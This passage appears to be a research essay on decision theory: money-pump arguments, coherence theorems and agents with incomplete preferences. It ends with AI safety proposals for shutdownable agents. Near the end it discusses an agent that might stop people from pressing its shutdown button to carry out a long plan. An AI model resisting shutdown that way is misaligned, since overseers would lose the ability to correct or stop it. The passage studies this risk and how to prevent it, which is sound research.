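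As stated, the policy only looks backward, so it can still leave the agent with less than it could have had. Suppose the agent starts with A−, and someone offers B for it and will then offer A for B. If the agent refuses B, it keeps (4, 2) when it could have had (5, 2), yet it hasn't taken anything worse than what it turned down. Thornley later gave a rule that covers this case by having the agent make the first trade when it can see that A will be available afterward.

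### Is there a coherence theorem?

Thornley argues that no theorem shows an agent must either maximize expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem derive expected utility from axioms that don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does show that undominated policies are those that maximize expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

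Yudkowsky answered by offering to supply the missing assumptions. For transitivity, he pointed to the cyclic money pump. If an agent can't compare two goods, he said he would swap them in whichever direction helps the pump, since the agent has no preference against the swap.

Thornley replied that the argument about circles establishes only that preferences don't run in a circle, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. An agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has no preference between X and Z, violates transitivity without having circular preferences. Another commenter found a money pump that works if this agent is indifferent between X and Z. The agent starts with Z, pays a dollar to trade it for Y, and pays another to trade Y for X. It then accepts Z plus a dollar in exchange for X, because the dollar breaks the tie, and so ends up with Z again and a dollar less than it started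 with.

Thornley accepted this, but pointed out that it doesn't work if the agent has a gap between X and Z, because an extra dollar may not make the agent prefer one to the other. The commenter then suggested letting the agent choose between X and Z, hoping it would take Z and pay two pennies to trade up to X. But an agent that looks ahead knows that taking Z would leave it with X minus two pennies, so it takes X right away.

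An agent with incomplete preferences that follows Thornley's policy refuses the swap that would hurt it. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete example of something that powerfully steers the future, isn't dominated, and can't be viewed as an expected utility maximizer. Otherwise, he said, one might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete.

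Thornley's example was little more than A, A− and B with the preferences described above. A fuller example might be a delivery program that finds every route that no other route beats on both speed and safety, then picks one of them at random. Such a program could be very capable. One reader objected that adding a tie-breaking rule would be enough to make it a utility maximizer. That is true, but it doesn't show that the program will acquire such a rule.

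### Paying to avoid an offer

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness with a more elaborate pump. Gustafsson agrees that nothing forces the agent to trade A for B and then B for A−, but holds that doing so is irrational, and that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice. The second trade can't be the irrational one, because A is already gone by then and its loss is a sunk cost. So the first trade must be irrational. Its rationality can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so giving up A is irrational even if the agent then keeps B.

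A rational agent therefore avoids any path that might leave it worse off than a sure alternative and can't leave it better off. This precaution protects it from the simple money pump but exposes it to another. Suppose the agent holds (5, 2) and knows it will get up to four offers, and that the offers will stop once it accepts one.

| Offer | What it gets by accepting | What could happen if it refuses | What precaution recommends |
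|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | It ends up with (3, 2) or (2, 5) | Accept |
| 2 | (3, 2) | It ends up with (2, 5) | Either |
| 3 | (2, 5) | It ends up with (5, 2) or (2, 4) | Accept |
| 4 | (2, 4) | It keeps (5, 2) | Either |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. The agent might accept or refuse offer 4, so refusing offer 3 could leave it with (2, 4) instead of (2, 5). It would therefore accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between (3, 2) and (2, 5), which the agent can't rank. Refusing offer 1 might leave it with (3, 2), so it accepts (4, 2). That is one point less than the (5, 2) it could have kept by refusing every offer.

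Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on this argument. But the pump works only if the agent might accept (2, 4) after refusing (2, 5), and Thornley's policy forbids that. An agent that knows it will follow the policy can refuse without risk of later accepting (2, 4). If it also looks ahead, as Thornley's later rule requires, it will see that refusing every offer is better than accepting (4, 2).

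### Sticking to a plan

Whether the agent can rely on its policy is part of an older dispute about *resolute choice*, which means sticking to a plan even when one would otherwise choose differently. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all.

An agent could follow its plan against its own preferences, which Gustafsson considers irrational because those preferences already include everything the agent cares about. It could change its preferences to match the plan, but needing to do so suggests something was wrong with the original ones. It could make itself unable to deviate, like Odysseus tied to the mast, but the original problem didn't include that option. Or it could have a preference for keeping to its plans, or one for not being exploited. Gustafsson replies that a past plan is no reason to act once the reasons for adopting it are gone.

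Thornley's policy is closest to the remaining version, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. In the simple pump, the agent plans to end up with B and doesn't prefer A− to B, so it keeps B. Gustafsson objects that deviating wouldn't be irrational, since the agent doesn't prefer B to A− either.

This may be right about rationality, but coherence arguments in AI safety are meant to predict what capable systems will do. If keeping B isn't irrational, developers could build an agent that always keeps it, and nobody could take a point from that agent this way. Gustafsson would still say the agent was wrong to give up A, but it loses nothing by its own standards, so it has no obvious reason to change.

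*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) explains that planners which depart from expected utility through resolute choice can't use dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a decision problem backward one piece at a time. The paper treats resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves and proposes versions that avoid dominated strategies and are still practical to compute.

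### Counting A− as two outcomes

Suppose we watch an agent that follows Thornley's policy. Between A and B, it sometimes takes A and sometimes B. It sometimes takes A− over B if it has never had the chance of A. But it always takes A over A−. If outcomes are pairs of scores, a function that the agent maximizes must satisfy

$$u(B)\ge u(A)>u(A^-)\ge u(B)$$

which is impossible. (As in the language models that seemed to switch between rankings, a mixture of several functions could still fit.)

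The contradiction disappears if we treat "A− after giving up A" as a separate outcome from plain A−. We can then assign a utility of 0 to A− after giving up A, and 1 to A, B and plain A−. The agent may pick any outcome worth 1 and never takes the one worth 0. Taking A− when A is on offer also counts as giving up A, so the function also explains why the agent chooses A over A−. Maurice's preferences became consistent in the same way, once staying home counted as two outcomes.

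The claim that an agent with several objectives collapses into a scalar maximizer has content only if it specifies what the scalar may depend on. A few repeated choices can refute the claim if the scalar may depend only on the two scores. If the scalar may also depend on what the agent has given up, the agent already counted as a scalar maximizer before the supposed collapse.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* studies such agents formally. When a reader asked for an example of behavior that complete preferences can't represent, Petersen gave one, and later added that one can always rationalize a decision afterward, but that the hard part is prediction. In essence, the agent in the example picks B−, which is (2, 4), from A, A− and B−. A scalar on which A and B− tie explains this choice. But B is better than B−, so the same scalar predicts that the agent will always pick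 B from A, B and B−, when in fact it sometimes picks A.

The reader answered that if complete preferences could always have produced the behavior, one might as well build an agent that has them. The scalar that assigns 0 or 1 according to what the agent has given up predicts correctly if we extend it to give 0 to anything worse than an option the agent has turned down. But we need the ranking on two objectives to define this scalar, so its predictions still come entirely from the incomplete preferences.

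### Two people and a pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue for a version of the collapse that could turn out to be false. They imagine themselves, John and David, choosing a pizza together. From time to time someone offers to replace their pizza with another, and either can veto the trade.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
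| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others. This is the same pattern as A, A− and B. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With both vetoes, they keep what they have, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree in advance to drop both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. In effect, they have replaced mushroom with pepperoni. If one offer is more common than the other, they can choose the probability of dropping each veto so that they still get anchovy as often as before.

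Their joint choices now follow a single ranking: pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because a system can do better by its own standards by completing them. This claim is about named features, the toppings, so observing the pair's trades could refute it.

Thornley objected that John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they looked ahead while trading, they would accept anchovy whenever they expected to trade it for pepperoni later, and wouldn't need a contract. If they never looked ahead, they wouldn't notice the loss or have a reason to sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated this objection and suggested that the planning might come from a designer or a training process when the agent itself doesn't plan.

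Even then, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose a shortsighted agent picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Half the time, picking B would have led to something better than A, and the other half, picking A would have led to something better than B. The chance that the agent misses an improvement is

$$0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$$

whatever $p$ is, so a fixed preference for either option gains nothing. If the first situation arises 60 percent of the time, always picking B lowers the chance to 40 percent, but an agent that looked ahead would never miss the improvement. Thornley accepts that training could still push a system toward complete preferences.

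### Avoiding dominated plans without completeness

Petersen's article gives a precise rule for agents that look ahead. It builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, only that no cycle of preferences contain a strict preference. The agent first discards any option that is worse than another, and then any option exactly as good as a discarded one.

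Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds that the agent may not choose a plan that was worse than another plan available earlier. In the simple pump, the plan that ends with A− is out from the beginning because A is better. The agent can plan for A or for B, and if it goes for B, A− is still out when the second offer comes. Petersen proves that agents with stable preferences who follow this rule never carry out a dominated plan, even when chance affects what happens. (Petersen also has an article on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in the journal *Theory and Decision*.)

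Petersen argues that the rule doesn't gradually complete the agent's preferences, comparing the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water, and it may do so next time.

The rule does narrow the agent's choices when an offer comes as a surprise. If the agent gives up A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A−, it will always keep B, although it has no preference between B and A−. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. If the agent's options are incomparable with one another and it prefers nothing else to any of them, its choice among them stays open regardless of surprises.

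Petersen also shows that if outcomes fall into classes, with each outcome comparable to every other in its class and to none outside it, at least one outcome per class stays open. This result doesn't apply to our agent, because (5, 2) and (2, 5) are both comparable with (2, 2) but not with each other.

### Gambles across a gap

An agent that avoids dominated plans can still face a difficulty. Suppose the agent ranks gambles by their average score on each objective. It prefers a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which averages (5, 5), to a certain (4, 4), even though it prefers neither possible result of the flip to (4, 4).

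This violates a principle that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that the principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of outcomes. It proposes giving up independence, so allowing incompleteness may mean giving up more than one of the four axioms.

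Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two other principles, which the following gambles bring into conflict.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A = (5, 2) | B = (2, 5) |
| Second gamble | B− = (2, 4) | A− = (4, 2) |

A fair coin decides both gambles. The first yields A or B, and the second yields something worse than A or something worse than B. Under Stochastic Dominance, the agent must therefore prefer the first. But however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two results, so under Statewise Maximality it needn't regard the second gamble as worse.

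A scalar that ranks A above A− and B above B− never produces this conflict. The second gamble could be at least as good on both sides of the coin only if B− were at least as good as A, and A− at least as good as B. Together with the first two rankings, that would make A better than itself.

### Leaving a gap on purpose

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes building AI agents with incomplete preferences. The agent ranks short runs against one another and long runs against one another, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, so no single utility function represents its preferences. It is meant to work well for as long as it runs, without giving anything up to bring its shutdown forward or put it off.

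Wentworth doubted that Petersen's results would be enough for safety. An agent that settles on a plan at the start may then act as if its preferences were complete, and could stop people from pressing the shutdown button because its plan requires it to keep running for a long time. Wentworth argued that safety depends on what the agent does, not on which other plans it might have adopted. Petersen agreed that the rule isn't sufficient on its own. The full proposal adds further requirements, but Petersen had not yet worked out formally how they combine with the rule.

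*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a robot that can act, do nothing, or defer to a person. The robot has several utilities and may act only when one option is strictly better. Deferring is never dominated if the person is rational, but it is always dominated if the person makes mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty. Incomplete preferences alone therefore don't make a robot defer to fallible people.

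Developers can test whether a trained system has the intended gap by making the short run slightly more rewarding and leaving the long run unchanged. If the system had been choosing each about half the time and now always takes the short run, its preferences contained a tie rather than a gap.
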